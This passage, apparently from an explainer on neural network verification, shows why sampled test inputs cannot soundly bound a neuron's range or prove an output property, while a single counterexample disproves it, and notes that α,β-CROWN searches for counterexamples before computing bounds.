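None of the outputs is negative, yet the input $(2,1)$ gives −1.

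Estimating a neuron's range from tests would make a proof unsound for the same reason. From the last two inputs in the table, a tool might estimate that $z_2$ always lies between −13 and −4. It would then treat the second neuron as always inactive and "prove" that the output can't be negative.

A failed test, however, is conclusive, because one counterexample disproves the property. In Davis and colleagues' experiments, α,β-CROWN therefore searched for a counterexample first and calculated bounds only if it found none.
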